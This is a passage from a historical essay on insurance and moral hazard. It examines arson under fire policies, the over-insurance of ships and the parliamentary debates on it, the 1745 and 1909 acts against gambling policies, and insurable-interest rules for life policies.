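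A great many honest people broke the conditions without knowing it. In 1937 the legal scholar George Goble compared Illinois property records with the standard fire policy. Baker reports that Goble concluded that 28 per cent of all fire policies on real property in the state were void, as were 55 per cent of those on property with joint owners. His survey shows that insurers could not have enforced the conditions strictly and kept their customers, although it was done well after the nineteenth century and cannot establish how many policies were void when insurers first wrote the conditions.

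The underwriters replied to Goble that they paid anyway if they believed the claimant was honest. So after a fire, the adjuster judged the claimant's character instead of relying on the proof that a court would demand. If he suspected arson, he could reject the claim over a fault in the paperwork that he would have overlooked for someone else.

This could make arson less attractive. Suppose the bookseller has a 28 per cent chance of holding a void policy, cannot tell whether he does, and expects the adjuster to use any defect against him. His chance of collecting £1,000 falls to 72 per cent, so the fire brings in £720 on average and still pays if he faces no other danger. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone proves the arson and he suffers the £2,000 penalty, the average falls to £584, slightly less than the novels are worth, so the two threats together would just deter him.

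However, a man who plans a fire can read his policy beforehand and make sure he meets the condition. It is then more likely to void the cover of an owner who had an accident and never expected to make a claim. If the adjuster shares the usual suspicions of strangers or Jews, he may deny such an owner cover because of who the owner is, and give a defect in the title as the official reason.

Head office relied on adjusters for the information in its files, but adjusters had their own interests and could pay a doubtful claim to avoid a quarrel. *Arson Trust*, a newspaper report of 1913, said that fourteen insurance adjusters in Chicago were suspected of involvement in organised arson. A city fire official said that men there competed to burn buildings, and charged 20 per cent of the insurance money for a small fire. After paying an arsonist at that rate, the bookseller could still have made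 £200 more than his novels were worth.

### Did any of this reduce losses?

Baker doubts that nineteenth-century insurers could have known which precautions worked. A company could tell whether a line of business or a group of agencies made money, but it could not trace the result to any particular precaution. American insurers openly cooperated in setting rates, writing contracts and training staff, so there was seldom a company that did things differently to compare against. Each company kept its records in its own way and treated them as private. Insurers also introduced new conditions several at a time. Nobody checked whether rejected applicants' property burned, so an insurer that was wrong about strangers or Jews would never have found out.

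Baker also thinks that talk of moral hazard had other uses. An adjuster who questioned a claim could say he was protecting the public from fraud, and a company that wanted to raise its rates could blame dishonest policyholders. The insurance manager Thomas Chard blamed them in 1875, when he told a meeting of underwriters that moral hazard was costing them between $10 million and $15 million a year. Such complaints were hard to reconcile with the industry's assurances that it did business only with respectable people. Chard's figure may have been right, but nobody could have calculated it without knowing how many fires were deliberate.

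Pearson gives a more sympathetic picture of British insurers. In the eighteenth century their business still depended heavily on personal trust, but as it grew, knowing customers' reputations thoroughly became virtually impossible. Insurers responded with what Pearson calls "imperfect methods". Life insurers, for example, commonly believed that a director could judge a man's health and character just by looking at him.

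The two historians used different evidence. Baker relied largely on manuals and trade journals, in which American insurers presented themselves to their agents and the public. Pearson studied the records of nearly fifty British fire offices from 1700 to 1850, which are also the basis of Pearson's *Insuring the industrial revolution* (2004). These records include the private minutes of directors' meetings. Directors had less reason to worry about appearances there, so the minutes are better evidence that insurers took the problem seriously, though they do not establish that screening reduced fires. Pearson also warns that so many records have disappeared that historians cannot be certain what figures the directors had.

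Insurers could cover the cost of arson by charging everyone more, so their survival does not show that their precautions worked. After two years of heavy losses, which they attributed to arson, American fire insurers met in 1867 and agreed to raise their rates. A business magazine objected that this taxed honest owners for the crimes of others, and said the companies ought to examine their customers more carefully. Campbell complained in 1902 that insurers had spent at least two generations agreeing to keep rates so high that they could safely treat moral hazard as secondary. A New York legislative committee, which Brearley quotes, said the old type of underwriter did not consider it his business to interfere if people preferred to burn their property, provided that he collected enough in premiums to pay for the fires.

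## Did it work to limit the payment to the loss?

In its 1867 guide, the Aetna told its fire insurance agents that the insured should never profit from a loss. This limit works without proof of arson, but the insurer has to know what the property was worth to the owner and has to want the limit. Insurers of buildings had trouble valuing them, while insurers of ships often preferred a value they knew was too high.

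### What a burnt building was worth

American fire policies covered property for its actual cash value, which adjusters usually calculated as the cost of replacing it minus depreciation for age and wear. Suppose a house would cost $10,000 to rebuild and the adjuster deducts 40 per cent for depreciation, so the owner receives $6,000. If he could have sold the building for $7,000, the fire has cost him $1,000. If the district has declined and he could have sold it for only $2,000, he has gained $4,000, even though the insurer followed its formula. The temptation to burn a building depends on what the owner could otherwise get for it, which the formula leaves out because it starts from the cost of rebuilding.

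Late in the century American insurers also adopted the co-insurance clause. It required the owner to buy cover equal to a stated share of the property's value, often 80 per cent, and reduced every payment if he bought less:

payment = loss × (cover bought ÷ cover required)

The payment could not exceed the loss or the cover bought. An 80 per cent clause required the owner of a $10,000 warehouse to buy $8,000 of cover. If he had bought only $4,000, he would receive $1,000 after a fire that did $2,000 of damage and bear the other $1,000 himself.

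Insurers wanted this clause because most fires destroy only part of a building. Without it, an owner could buy a small policy for a small premium and still collect in full for nearly every fire he was likely to have. The clause made an under-insured owner bear part of each loss, which gave him a reason to be careful, but he could escape this by buying more cover, as the insurer hoped he would. It did nothing about over-insurance. Some American policies dealt with that through a three-fourths value clause, which limited the payment to three-quarters of the property's value. The Edinburgh bookseller would then have received £450 for his £600 of novels, provided that the insurer could find out what they were worth.

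Parliament had tried another method in the Fires Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774. One section let an insurer that suspected fraud or arson spend the insurance money on rebuilding. Its stated purpose was to deter people from burning their houses for the money. The insurer had to rebuild if anyone with an interest in the building, such as a mortgage lender, asked. The rule had a great advantage over the ban on arson, because an insurer needed only suspicion to use it. An innocent owner under suspicion lost little, since he still got his house back.

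Rebuilding instead of paying cash deters an owner who needs money, but not one who wants a new building. The church trustees Peabody knew, who openly wished their church would burn, would have welcomed a rebuilt one. The rule also applied only to buildings. An English court decided in 1864 that it covered all of England and not just London, but it did not extend to Scotland. It therefore did not cover the bookseller's novels, which were goods in Scotland.

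### Holding insurers to the sum they had sold

A company that meant to pay only the cash value after a fire had little reason to stop its agents on commission from over-insuring customers. At the Scottish rates of 1830, the bookseller paid about £1 a year, including duty, for the last £400 of his cover, which he could never honestly collect. A company could take such premiums for years without inspecting the property, then discover after a fire that the property had been worth much less than the insured amount.

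American states, beginning with Wisconsin in 1874, responded with valued policy laws. If a fire wholly destroyed an insured building, Wisconsin's law took the sum named in the policy as the building's true value and required the insurer to pay it. Insurers could no longer profit from selling useless cover, and they had a new reason to inspect buildings before insuring them.

The law removed the limit on payment but kept the ban on arson, since it made an exception for owners who had criminally caused the fire. If such a law had covered the bookseller's stock, he would have been entitled to £1,000 instead of £600, and would again have had a reason to burn it. The insurer could have prevented this by refusing to sell him more than £600 of cover, so the law's effect depended on how insurers responded.

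### Do larger payments cause more fires?

*Playing with Fire* (Molk, 2018) tested the valued policy laws with an insurance industry database that gave the cause of loss for more than four million homeowners' claims between 2002 and 2011. Eighteen states had such laws for houses. Houses in those states burned less often than houses elsewhere, a difference of roughly $250 million of damage a year. They should have burned more often if owners respond to the chance of a profit. Louisiana provided a second test when it unexpectedly removed the chance of profit in 2008. Fire losses there rose afterwards instead of falling.

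Molk offers two explanations. Few homeowners know about these laws, and people act on what they believe will affect their payment, such as the price of their house, even when it doesn't. Insurers do know about the laws, and may check more carefully before selling a policy in a state that will make them pay the amount stated in it.

These results are good evidence that the laws did not cause a large rise in arson among homeowners, but weaker evidence that larger payments are harmless. States with valued policy laws may differ from the others in ways that affect fires, and Louisiana is only one state, which changed its rule while house prices were falling nationally. Most house fires are accidents, so a few extra arsons would be hard to detect among them. Most homeowners also live in the house they insure, and in a fire they would lose a good deal that insurers don't pay for.

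Landlords in declining districts are closer to the bookseller's position. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studies what happened when American states offered these landlords generous insurance. In 1968 Congress authorised Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which sold cover to owners whom private insurers had turned away, mostly in inner cities. Twenty-six states had plans by 1970. Many plans paid replacement cost less depreciation, which in a declining district was often more than the building would sell for. In 1973 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that some slum landlords had insured buildings for 20 to 30 times what they had paid for them.

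No systematic records show which buildings had FAIR policies, so the researchers inferred where the plans mattered most. They used old city directories to map insurers' offices in 26 large cities in 1940 and 1967, and identified the neighbourhoods that insurers had left. They measured how the number of pre-war homes changed in those neighbourhoods after 1968, compared with other neighbourhoods in the same city. They then compared that difference between states that adopted plans early and states that did not, because neighbourhoods that insurers had left would probably have lost housing even without the plans.

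Ellen and colleagues estimate that an affected neighbourhood lost 313 pre-war homes on average because of the plans, or 29.8 per cent of the housing it had in 1950. The losses were mainly in rented buildings and those with several flats, where an owner is least likely to live.

The estimate combines the effects of excessive payment with those of the plans' other faults. Plans could not refuse a building because of the dangers of its neighbourhood, and insurers shared the losses, so no single company gained much by being careful. The study also counts lost homes rather than fires, so it includes buildings that landlords neglected until they were fit only for demolition. Neighbourhoods in the comparison states that had lost their insurers made up only 4 per cent of the sample. A federal inquiry in 1978 found no conclusive evidence that FAIR plans encouraged arson, although officials in Illinois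 classed a third of their plan's fire claims in 1977 as arson.

The two studies can be reconciled, because both the insurers and the owners were in different positions. Under a valued policy law, an insurer could still decline to over-insure a house. FAIR officials felt unable to turn away even owners whose buildings had burned suspiciously before, and in Illinois they refused only 1 per cent of applicants. A landlord with a half-empty building also loses much less in a fire than a family that loses its home. Ellen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eriksen and Carson, which found that fires, including suspicious ones, become more common when local house prices fall. This evidence fits the view that a high payment is most dangerous when the owner's stake in the building has shrunk and the insurer cannot refuse coverage.

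### Over-insured ships

Marine insurance had used valued policies long before Wisconsin imposed them on fire insurers. The shipowner and the underwriters, who took on the risk, agreed on the ship's value in advance, and courts would not reopen the figure unless an underwriter proved fraud. This was convenient because a sunken ship is hard to value, and because banks would lend against a policy whose amount was beyond dispute. It also meant British law set no effective limit on what an owner could gain from a wreck.

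Samuel Plimsoll, the member of Parliament for Derby, made the safety of merchant ships a national cause. Hansard records that in 1873 he asked the Commons for a royal commission that would examine over-insurance as well as overloading, bad repair and undersized crews. By his count, an average of 2,754 people a year had died at sea between 1868 and 1871. Joseph Samuda, a shipbuilder who also wanted an inquiry, proposed that every owner should bear a large part of his own risk. He pointed out that the Cunard line did not insure its fleet and had lost at most one ship in more than twenty years.

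The commission reported in 1873 and 1874. It agreed that marine insurance was meant to be a contract of indemnity and that the law let owners recover more than they had lost, but it thought Parliament should not interfere with these contracts without revising the whole of insurance law. Thomas Brassey, a former member of the commission, raised the matter again in the Commons in 1875. According to Hansard, his main example was the *Sir William Eyre*, which her owners valued at £8,000. She ran aground on a voyage to New Zealand, sailed on to Calcutta after temporary repairs, and was later lost in a cyclone. Her owners collected £18,000 in all: £6,000 for the first damage, £4,000 for the freight they would have earned on the way home, and £8,000 on a separate policy that covered her after she reached Calcutta.

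Freight, the money a shipowner earns for carrying cargo, was a particular problem because he could insure the gross amount. Brassey described a steamer that would earn £12,000 on a voyage to Calcutta and back. If it sank soon after leaving England, the owner still recovered £12,000 and avoided about £4,500 in canal dues, coal, wages and other costs, so on the freight alone he did better than if it had completed the voyage.

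In the same debate, Sir John Lubbock described a ship that her owner had insured for £36,000. Her crew abandoned her, but another vessel brought her into port. Repairs would have cost £16,000, and the owner swore that she would be worth only £15,000 once repaired. The law treated a ship as totally lost if repairing her would cost more than she would then be worth, so the owner obtained the full £36,000 by proving how little his ship was worth.

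The law was much stricter with sailors than with shipowners. A seaman's wages stopped when his ship was lost, and he was not allowed to insure them, because he might then try less hard to save the ship. Several speakers asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the owner, who chose the crew and paid for the repairs.

J. W. Barclay, a member with some experience of underwriting, wanted to go beyond indemnity and make the owner bear part of every loss. Opponents said this would ruin small shipowners. But Barclay had found that of the 37 smallest vessels at Aberdeen, nine were uninsured and 19 were insured for no more than half their value. Lord Eslington asked what would stop an owner from insuring the remainder somewhere else. Barclay proposed reducing the lawful policy by the amount of any secret one. If the legal limit was £5,000 and an owner secretly bought another £1,000 of cover,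 his ordinary underwriters would owe him only £4,000.

The shipowners' most serious reply was that a ship's value varies. David MacIver, a Liverpool shipowner, said that some ships had been worth £7 a ton a few years earlier, had risen to £17 and now stood at £14. Another member argued that a man with a single ship would suffer far more from its loss than a company with a fleet, and could reasonably insure it for more than its price. Both points are sound and justify some tolerance in a valuation, but they do not explain how an owner could be allowed one value for his ship when he bought the policy and less than half of it when he claimed.

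### Chamberlain's bill

The government failed to pass a bill on the subject in 1876. Joseph Chamberlain tried again in 1884 as president of the Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping. In his speech, reported in Hansard, he argued that safety depended on many small precautions, none of which was certain to save a life, and that an owner who would profit from a wreck was unlikely to take all of them. He did not accuse owners in general of sinking their ships deliberately.

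He had good evidence that over-insurance was common. Three valuers, none of whom knew the others' figures, assessed 23 ships at an average total of £434,000, but the ships were insured for £569,000, or 31 per cent more. He also examined 62 ships in which owners were offering shares for sale, and these were insured for 19 per cent more than the £1.09 million implied by the asking prices. When news came that the *State of Florida* had sunk, shares in the company that owned her rose on the Glasgow exchange from 72s. 6d. to 90s. They fell again after investors learned that she had been in a collision, for which the company might have to pay damages.

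Chamberlain had more difficulty showing that over-insurance sank ships. Twelve steamship companies that bore some or all of their own risk lost one man in 840 each year by wreck, against one in 148 on other British steamers. He also compared 220 uninsured Swedish coasting steamers, which had lost three in ten years, with 215 English ones, presumably insured, which had lost 17. But a company that could afford to go without insurance could probably also afford better ships and officers. A report from Valparaiso avoids part of this problem because it covers the same port before and after underwriters agreed to make owners bear a quarter of the risk. Owners then spent heavily on repairs, and losses became rare. However, Chamberlain's only source for this was a letter that gave no figures.

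His bill would have voided any insurance beyond a ship's true value. MacIver replied that fraudulent over-insurance was already a crime, and that the bill would put every policy in doubt and help underwriters who preferred collecting premiums to paying claims. Charles Palmer, a shipbuilder, warned that banks would stop lending on policies and that German competitors would gain. Edward Stanhope, who had served at the Board of Trade, agreed that over-insurance made owners careless, but objected that the bill would let an underwriter reopen a valuation over an error of one penny.

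Even Stephen Williamson, a sympathetic shipowner, saw that limiting the payment to a ship's current price could hurt honest owners. Friends of his had ordered two ships in 1882 at £12 13s. 9d. a ton, and by 1884 similar ships cost £2 a ton less. If the ships sank and the underwriters paid only the current price, the owners would lose heavily through no fault of their own. Paying only the market price removes the profit from a wreck, but it also removes some of the protection that an honest owner wanted to buy.

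Chamberlain had already conceded much of this before the debate. Underwriters could challenge only an unreasonable excess in the valuation, and only if those who had taken on at least half the risk agreed. This would have been a weak limit, because the underwriters had already accepted the valuation and would have to offend a customer to dispute it. In any case, he had to withdraw the bill, which had 101 clauses and dealt with much besides insurance.

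### Why underwriters accepted high valuations

The same kind of case was still coming before the courts a quarter of a century later. In 1910 Lord Ellenborough told the House of Lords about the *Cadoxton*, a thirty-year-old steamer whose crew had abandoned her off the mouth of the Channel. According to Hansard, the court of inquiry found that she was worth at most £6,000 but insured for £14,000. The court could not explain why she had taken in water, and found that the master and chief engineer had failed to take obvious steps to save her. But it had no evidence that either man stood to gain, or knew that the owners did. If her owners had faced the bookseller's £2,000 penalty, sinking her would have been profitable unless the chance of proof was more than one half.

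The case of the *Kingswell* helps to explain why anyone would insure a ship on such terms. Her owners bought her for £9,000 in 1909 and insured her for £15,000, and her crew abandoned her in bad weather in the Aegean the following January. Her manager had tried and failed to insure her for rather less. Lord Hamilton, replying for the government, said that underwriters sometimes insisted on a high value for old ships because of the cost of repairs. Old ships were cheap to buy but needed repairs more often than new ones, and insurers had to pay for damage as well as total loss.

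The premium was a percentage of the ship's agreed value, but a broken propeller cost the same to mend whatever that value was. At 15 per cent a year, an underwriter would receive £1,350 for a ship valued at £9,000 and £2,100 for the same ship valued at £14,000. The extra £750 helped to pay for repairs. In return, he promised to pay another £5,000 if the ship sank, which was a good bargain for him as long as its chance of sinking that year stayed below 15 per cent. But the higher value also gave the owner a reason to let that chance rise.

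An article in *The Times* in February 1910, which Ellenborough recommended, suggested that underwriters keep a ship's high valuation for repairs but pay only a fraction of it, perhaps 75, 60 or 50 per cent, for a total loss. At 60 per cent, the owner of a ship worth £9,000 and valued at £14,000 would receive £8,400 if she sank. This would have solved the underwriters' difficulty and removed the owner's profit. Hamilton thought the plan favoured underwriters and did not see how the government could force anyone to adopt it. He said the Board of Trade would keep watching but was not ready to legislate.

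The courts reached over-insurance by another route in *‘Gunford’ Ship Co Ltd, and Liquidator v Thames and Mersey Marine Insurance*. The *Gunford* had a market value of about £9,000. Her master had not been to sea for 22 years, and had lost his ship on his last voyage. The insurance on her was as follows:

| What the policy covered | Real value | Insured for |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | about £9,000 | £19,000 |
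| Freight | £4,790, half of it paid before sailing | £5,500 |
| Disbursements (the expenses of the ship and voyage) | partly counted already in hull and freight | £4,600 |
| The manager's own policies | not stated | £6,500 |

The total was £35,600. The last two rows were honour policies, which had no legal force but which underwriters paid by custom. An owner could generally keep freight paid in advance even if the ship sank, so the company had about £11,400 at risk on the hull and freight. But its policies, excluding the manager's own, came to £29,100.

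The *Gunford* was lost, and the hull underwriters refused to pay. In June 1911 the House of Lords decided in their favour. The policy on disbursements partly duplicated the insurance on freight, and the owners had not told the hull underwriters about the honour policies. The Lords held that a careful underwriter would have wanted to know about so much extra insurance, and that hiding it released the underwriters from the contract.

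This was an improvement because concealment was easier to prove than that someone had sunk the ship, since an undisclosed policy leaves a document behind. But the judgment punished concealment and did not limit how much a ship could be insured for. An underwriter who knew about every policy and still agreed to value a £9,000 ship at £18,500 would have had to pay unless he could prove fraud. In March 1912, Ellenborough was again asking the government to act, with a list of fourteen ships that included the *Gunford* (Hansard, 1912).

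### Regulating the ship itself

Parliament had meanwhile tried to make ships safer without changing what their owners stood to gain. From the 1870s, Board of Trade officers could detain ships they thought unseaworthy. Chamberlain reported in 1884 that they had detained 832 since 1876 and had released only 13 without requiring repairs, a lighter load or some other change. Inspectors did not need to know why an owner had left a ship in poor condition, and they could examine it before it sank and the evidence was lost.

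Inspectors could not be everywhere, however. No officer saw the *Marlborough* leave, because she finished loading at eight one November night and sailed at five the next morning. She had about two feet less of her side above the water than the Board thought safe, and earlier crews had refused to sail in her again. Officers who did stop a ship risked a lawsuit. After they detained the *City of Limerick*, a survey court released her and the Board had to pay heavy damages. She later sank with everyone on board. Chamberlain admitted that his officers let doubtful ships go because they were afraid of making a mistake.

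Prosecuting the owners of bad ships worked no better. If the Board had allowed a ship to leave, the defence said the Board's officers must have thought her safe. If they had stopped her, the defence said the owner might have changed his mind before she sailed. MacIver knew of only one prosecution that had achieved anything by 1875, which sent the owners of the coaster *Nimrod* to prison. He thought they would have escaped if she had sunk.

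Inspection could also make owners less careful. Charles Norwood, a shipowner and MP for Hull, complained that people whose own interest should have made them cautious now left safety to the Board of Trade. Chamberlain partly agreed, and for a similar reason he refused to fix a minimum crew by law. He expected owners to treat any legal minimum as the normal number, which would leave some ships with fewer men than before.

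The load line, a mark on a ship's side that must stay above the water when she is loaded, was easier to enforce. An act of 1876 required the mark but let the owner choose where to put it, which made it nearly useless as a limit. An act of 1890 made owners place it according to the Board's rules. Anyone on the quay could then see whether a ship was overloaded before she left, without knowing her value, her insurance or her owner's intentions. The line dealt with overloading, one of the causes of wrecks that Plimsoll and his allies had complained of most, but it could not reveal a weak hull or an incompetent master.

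Deaths at sea fell. Brassey told the House of Lords in 1910 that wrecks and casualties had killed one crew member in 157 in 1887–8, one in 397 ten years later and one in 503 in 1907–8. He credited shipbuilders and shipowners, and still complained about vexatious surveys. The steepest fall came in the decade when the load line became compulsory, but steamers were also replacing sailing ships in those years, and Brassey's figures do not separate the effects of the two changes. A legal limit on insurance cannot have been the cause, because Parliament had never imposed one.

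## Did it help to forbid insurance by people with nothing to lose?

Parliament never limited how much a shipowner could insure his ship for, but from 1746 it forbade people with no stake in a British ship to insure it. Someone with no stake gains more from a wreck than an owner with the same policy, but he is much less able to cause one, since he does not choose the crew or pay for repairs. The danger came from those who knew somebody on board, or who could tell that a ship was likely to sink and chose not to warn anyone.

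### The acts of 1745 and 1774

In the early eighteenth century, underwriters commonly accepted policies made "interest or no interest", or "without further proof of interest than the policy", the phrase that later gave the P.P.I. policy its name. An underwriter who signed one agreed not to ask whether the holder owned any part of the ship or cargo, and English courts were reluctant to override that agreement.

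The Marine Insurance Act 1745 voided marine policies bought by people with nothing to lose. Its preamble, reprinted in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurable Interest* (2008), gave fraud as the main reason. According to the preamble, these policies had led people to lose great numbers of ships deliberately or let an enemy capture them in wartime, and smugglers had used them to insure illegal exports of wool. The preamble mentions gambling only after these abuses.

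The act banned the wording that had excused policyholders from proving an interest, though it did not define what an interest was. If an underwriter disputed a claim, the policyholder now had to show a court that he had stood to lose something. The act also banned policies "without benefit of salvage to the insurer". An insurer that pays for a total loss can normally claim whatever is left of the ship, and gamblers needed this clause because they had no wreck to hand over.

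Judges defined the interest a policyholder needed. In *Lucena v Craufurd* (1806), Lord Eldon held that the insured needed a right in the property, or a right under some contract about it. Mr Justice Lawrence thought it enough that the insured would benefit if the property survived and suffer if it did not. Eldon's test is easier to apply, because a title or a contract is usually on paper, but Lawrence's comes closer to testing whether the policyholder has something to lose. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015), the courts have gradually moved towards Lawrence's view.

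Betting on lives remained legal for another thirty years. People took out policies on George II and Sir Robert Walpole. A court martial condemned Admiral Byng after he failed to relieve Minorca, and people who had insured his life claimed their money when a firing squad shot him in 1757. Newspapers printed the odds that public figures would survive, and many readers believed that these people died sooner because they saw their odds.

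In the preamble to the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, Parliament gave only one reason for forbidding insurance by people with nothing to lose, which was that it had introduced "a mischievous kind of gaming". It did not mention murder. The act voided any insurance on a life, or on most other events, if the person who would benefit had no interest in it. The policy had to name that person, who could not recover more than the interest was worth. The act did not cover insurance on ships or goods.

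Under the courts' reading of the 1774 act, a man could insure his own life or his wife's for any sum without proving he would lose money. Almost everyone else had to show a financial loss that the law recognised. In *Hebden v West* (1863), a clerk had insured his employer's life for £5,000 with one company and £2,500 with another. He had seven years of employment at £600 a year, worth £4,200. He also owed the employer £4,700, which the employer had promised not to demand during his own lifetime. The court ignored this promise because it was not legally binding. The clerk had already collected £5,000 from the first company, more than the £4,200 his employment was worth, so the second owed him nothing.

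### Void policies that underwriters always paid

The 1745 act's only sanction was that underwriters could refuse to pay, so it depended on them to enforce it, and they chose to pay. Winston Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1909 that honour policies were "void in law" but valid in fact, because underwriters were so careful of their reputations that they never repudiated one (Hansard, 1909). When Lord Hamilton brought the same bill to the Lords, he compared the policies to racing debts, which people settled every Monday morning although no court would enforce them. An underwriter had the same commercial reason to pay a gambler as a fire insurer had to pay a suspected arsonist, and he had already taken a premium for the risk.

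Parliament could not easily ban honour (P.P.I.) policies altogether, because honest merchants used them. If the price of grain rose while a cargo was at sea, its owner could quickly cover the increase with one. Other merchants used them to protect a profit that was real but hard to prove. Owners also used them to over-insure, and Churchill said he could not find words that would separate over-insurance from the legitimate uses. So he left it alone and aimed his bill at people who had no connection with the ship.

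### The *Firth of Forth*, the *Albion* and the *Oxus*

Churchill cited three official inquiries in support of the bill. The first, in 1903, concerned the steamship *Firth of Forth*, which had run aground. A solicitor in Ireland, a cousin of her master, held speculative honour policies for £6,000. A man in Newcastle had insured her for £2,000 and, after the loss, bought shares in the company that owned her. Someone who was never identified had insured her for several thousand pounds more.

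The Board of Trade asked the court whether the master, the chief officer or the second officer had caused the damage by a wrongful act or fault. According to Churchill, the court found no evidence of how the damage had happened. Hansard (1903) adds that the second officer, a Mr Stobbs, was the only person who came out of the inquiry well. He had hired a lawyer because he risked losing his certificate, and the Board refused to repay him although the court had suggested that it should.

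The *Albion* was wrecked in 1908 at the entrance to the harbour of Corcubión in Spain, reportedly because her steering gear jammed. By Churchill's count, people with no financial interest in her had insured her for £12,000, in sums of £100 and up. Lord Ellenborough later put the total at £12,600. A clerk in Cardiff had a policy for £3,200. A Cardiff stevedore, who loaded and unloaded ships, had one for £2,000 and admitted that he had "spotted the winner" once before. The court condemned these policies but, according to the newspaper article *An Unfortunate Shipowner*, cleared the owner and everybody on board. The *Albion*'s owners had also over-insured her, so they gained from the wreck too.

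The *Oxus* sank without adequate explanation, and the inquiry took place in late 1908. Her crew had talked a good deal on the last voyage about the likelihood of losing her, and people in the insurance market considered her a "spotted ship", meaning one likely to be lost some day. A retired shipmaster in Cardiff had insured her for £1,000 against total loss. He had bet on four other ships and made money on two. He told the court that he relied on his own judgement, but the court did not believe him.

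According to Hansard, Hamilton gave more details about what was evidently the same man. The man had paid 100 guineas (£105) to insure a ship for £1,000 on one voyage. Of his five ships, three sank while his policies were running, one sank just after the policy expired, and one arrived safely.

At that price, the bet was fair if the ship had a 10.5 per cent chance of sinking on the voyage. Underwriters charged the owners of the old steamer *Kingswell* about 16 per cent for a whole year, including cover for damage. If each of the shipmaster's five ships had a 10.5 per cent chance of sinking in time for him to win, there was about a one in a hundred chance that three or more would. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because the inquiries came across only speculators who had won. If a hundred people in Cardiff had each made five such bets, at least one of them would probably have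 matched his record by luck.

He may also have known more than the underwriters about which ships were rotten. Hamilton thought the least one could infer from the evidence was that certain people had known something was wrong with a ship and had bet on her loss instead of telling her owners. A wager policy can therefore lead to deaths even if its holder has no way to sink the ship, because it gives him a financial reason to keep quiet.

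The bets also did harm even when the ship was not wrecked. They raised the premium an honest owner had to pay, and sometimes he could not insure his ship at all. Some owners who heard that strangers were betting against a ship dismissed all its officers, and sometimes the crew.

None of the three inquiries proved that anyone had wrecked a ship on purpose. In a debate the following year, recorded in Hansard's *Marine over insurance*, Hamilton said the case for the new law had rested "almost wholly on suspicion".

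### The act of 1909

Parliament's *Marine Insurance (Gambling Policies) Act, 1909* made it a crime to take out marine insurance without a genuine interest in the ship or cargo, or a genuine expectation of acquiring one. Magistrates could fine an offender up to £100 or imprison him for up to six months, and he forfeited any money he received from the policy. Brokers and insurers faced the same penalties if they knew the contract was a gamble.

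P.P.I. wording had excused a policy's holder from proving that he had an interest. Now, if he was prosecuted over a policy with that wording, he had to prove it. Churchill called this provision vital, because the prosecution would otherwise have had to prove a negative. The grain merchant had little to fear, since he could produce the papers for his cargo. To give suspects some protection, Parliament required the Attorney-General, or his equivalent in Scotland or Ireland, to consent to any prosecution. The suspect also had to have a chance to explain himself first, and prosecutors could not use his explanation against him.

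A ship's master or engineer could have passed any test of interest, because in a wreck he would lose his wages and perhaps his life. He could also do more than anyone else to cause a wreck. The act therefore banned honour policies for all the owner's employees except part owners, whatever they stood to lose. An officer could still insure his clothes and instruments, but only under an ordinary policy.

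Like the concealment in the *Gunford* case, this offence left a document behind. It was also complete as soon as the policyholder made the contract, while the ship was still afloat.

The fine was small, however, compared with what a well-informed speculator could win. Suppose he pays £105 for £1,000 of cover on a ship he knows has a 30 per cent chance of sinking. Without the act, his average profit is £195. If he has a one-in-five chance of being convicted, fined £100 and losing any insurance money, his average profit is still £115, so only the threat of prison is likely to stop him.

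An underwriter was easier to deter. If he thought the ship had a 10 per cent chance of sinking, he would expect to make £5 on the same contract, and a one-in-twenty chance of a £100 fine would cancel that. Under the old law, he risked his reputation if he refused to pay a gambler. The new act meant he could go to prison for dealing with one. The act was weak because it applied to him only if he knew the contract was a gamble, so he was safer if he asked no questions.

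Ellenborough said in 1910 that the act had "warned off" outsiders. According to Hansard, a government spokesman told the Lords in 1912 that very little of this insurance was believed to continue, but he gave no figures. The two Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, stated in 2008 that nobody had ever been prosecuted under the act. In 2015 they said only that they had found no evidence of prosecutions, and took this as a sign that the act had not been used for its purpose.

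The lack of prosecutions does not show whether the 1909 law worked, because there would be none if everyone obeyed it or if the authorities never enforced it. Telling these apart would require knowing how many people insured ships they had no stake in before and after 1909, and neither the ministers nor the Commissions had such a count. Counting lawsuits would not help, because underwriters paid these policies without going to court.

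There is weak evidence that the act worked. Ellenborough, who collected suspicious cases, described several ships lost in 1910 and 1911. He complained at length about insurance that benefited their owners and managers, but mentioned no policies held by outsiders. Such a policy would have helped his argument, so he may not have found any, but speculators may also have become better at hiding.

The act did nothing about the owners. Five months after it became law, an explosion sank the *Selworthy* near the Canaries. The government's inspector of explosives concluded that one or more of the ship's company had planted a charge such as dynamite in her hold, but there was not enough evidence to convict anyone. The ship had cost £8,000 and was insured for £15,750. The inspector pointed out that the loss would be very profitable to her owners, though he did not accuse them of obtaining the insurance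 dishonestly.

### Lives: a stake on the day of signing

The Life Assurance Act did not say when a policyholder had to have an interest in the insured life. The courts settled this in *Dalby v India and London Life Assurance Company* (1854). The Anchor company had insured the life of the Duke of Cambridge for a customer and passed on part of the risk by buying a policy from the India and London. The customer later gave up his policy, so the duke's death could no longer cost the Anchor anything. The Anchor kept paying premiums on its own policy and claimed when the duke died. The judges held that it could collect because it had an interest when it took out the policy.

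Requiring the holder of a life policy to have a stake only when he took it out protected people who had paid premiums for years and whose circumstances then changed. But that was the wrong moment for preventing moral hazard, because the holder is restrained by the stake he has when he could cause the death. A lender can keep a policy on a borrower who has repaid the loan, and a husband can keep one on a wife who has divorced him. Ship insurance had the reverse rule, which Parliament restated in 1906. The insured had to have an interest when the ship was lost, but did not need one when he took out the policy.

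People could also avoid the requirement from the start. Anyone may insure his own life and then assign the policy, which means giving somebody else the right to the money. In December 1880 The New Bloomfield Times, a Pennsylvania newspaper, reported that speculators were doing this with old and poor people. Each person agreed to be insured and assigned the policy to a speculator, who paid a small sum and promised a handsome coffin and a respectable burial. One man in Berks County held $104,000 of these policies.

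The insurers' own rules required applicants to be sound in body and mind. The newspaper said that one insured woman, Mrs Everhart, had not been even a medium risk for twenty years. A speculator could profit by misleading the insurer about an old woman's health and waiting for her to die. But he would profit more if she died sooner, and she was poor, frail and perhaps dependent on him.

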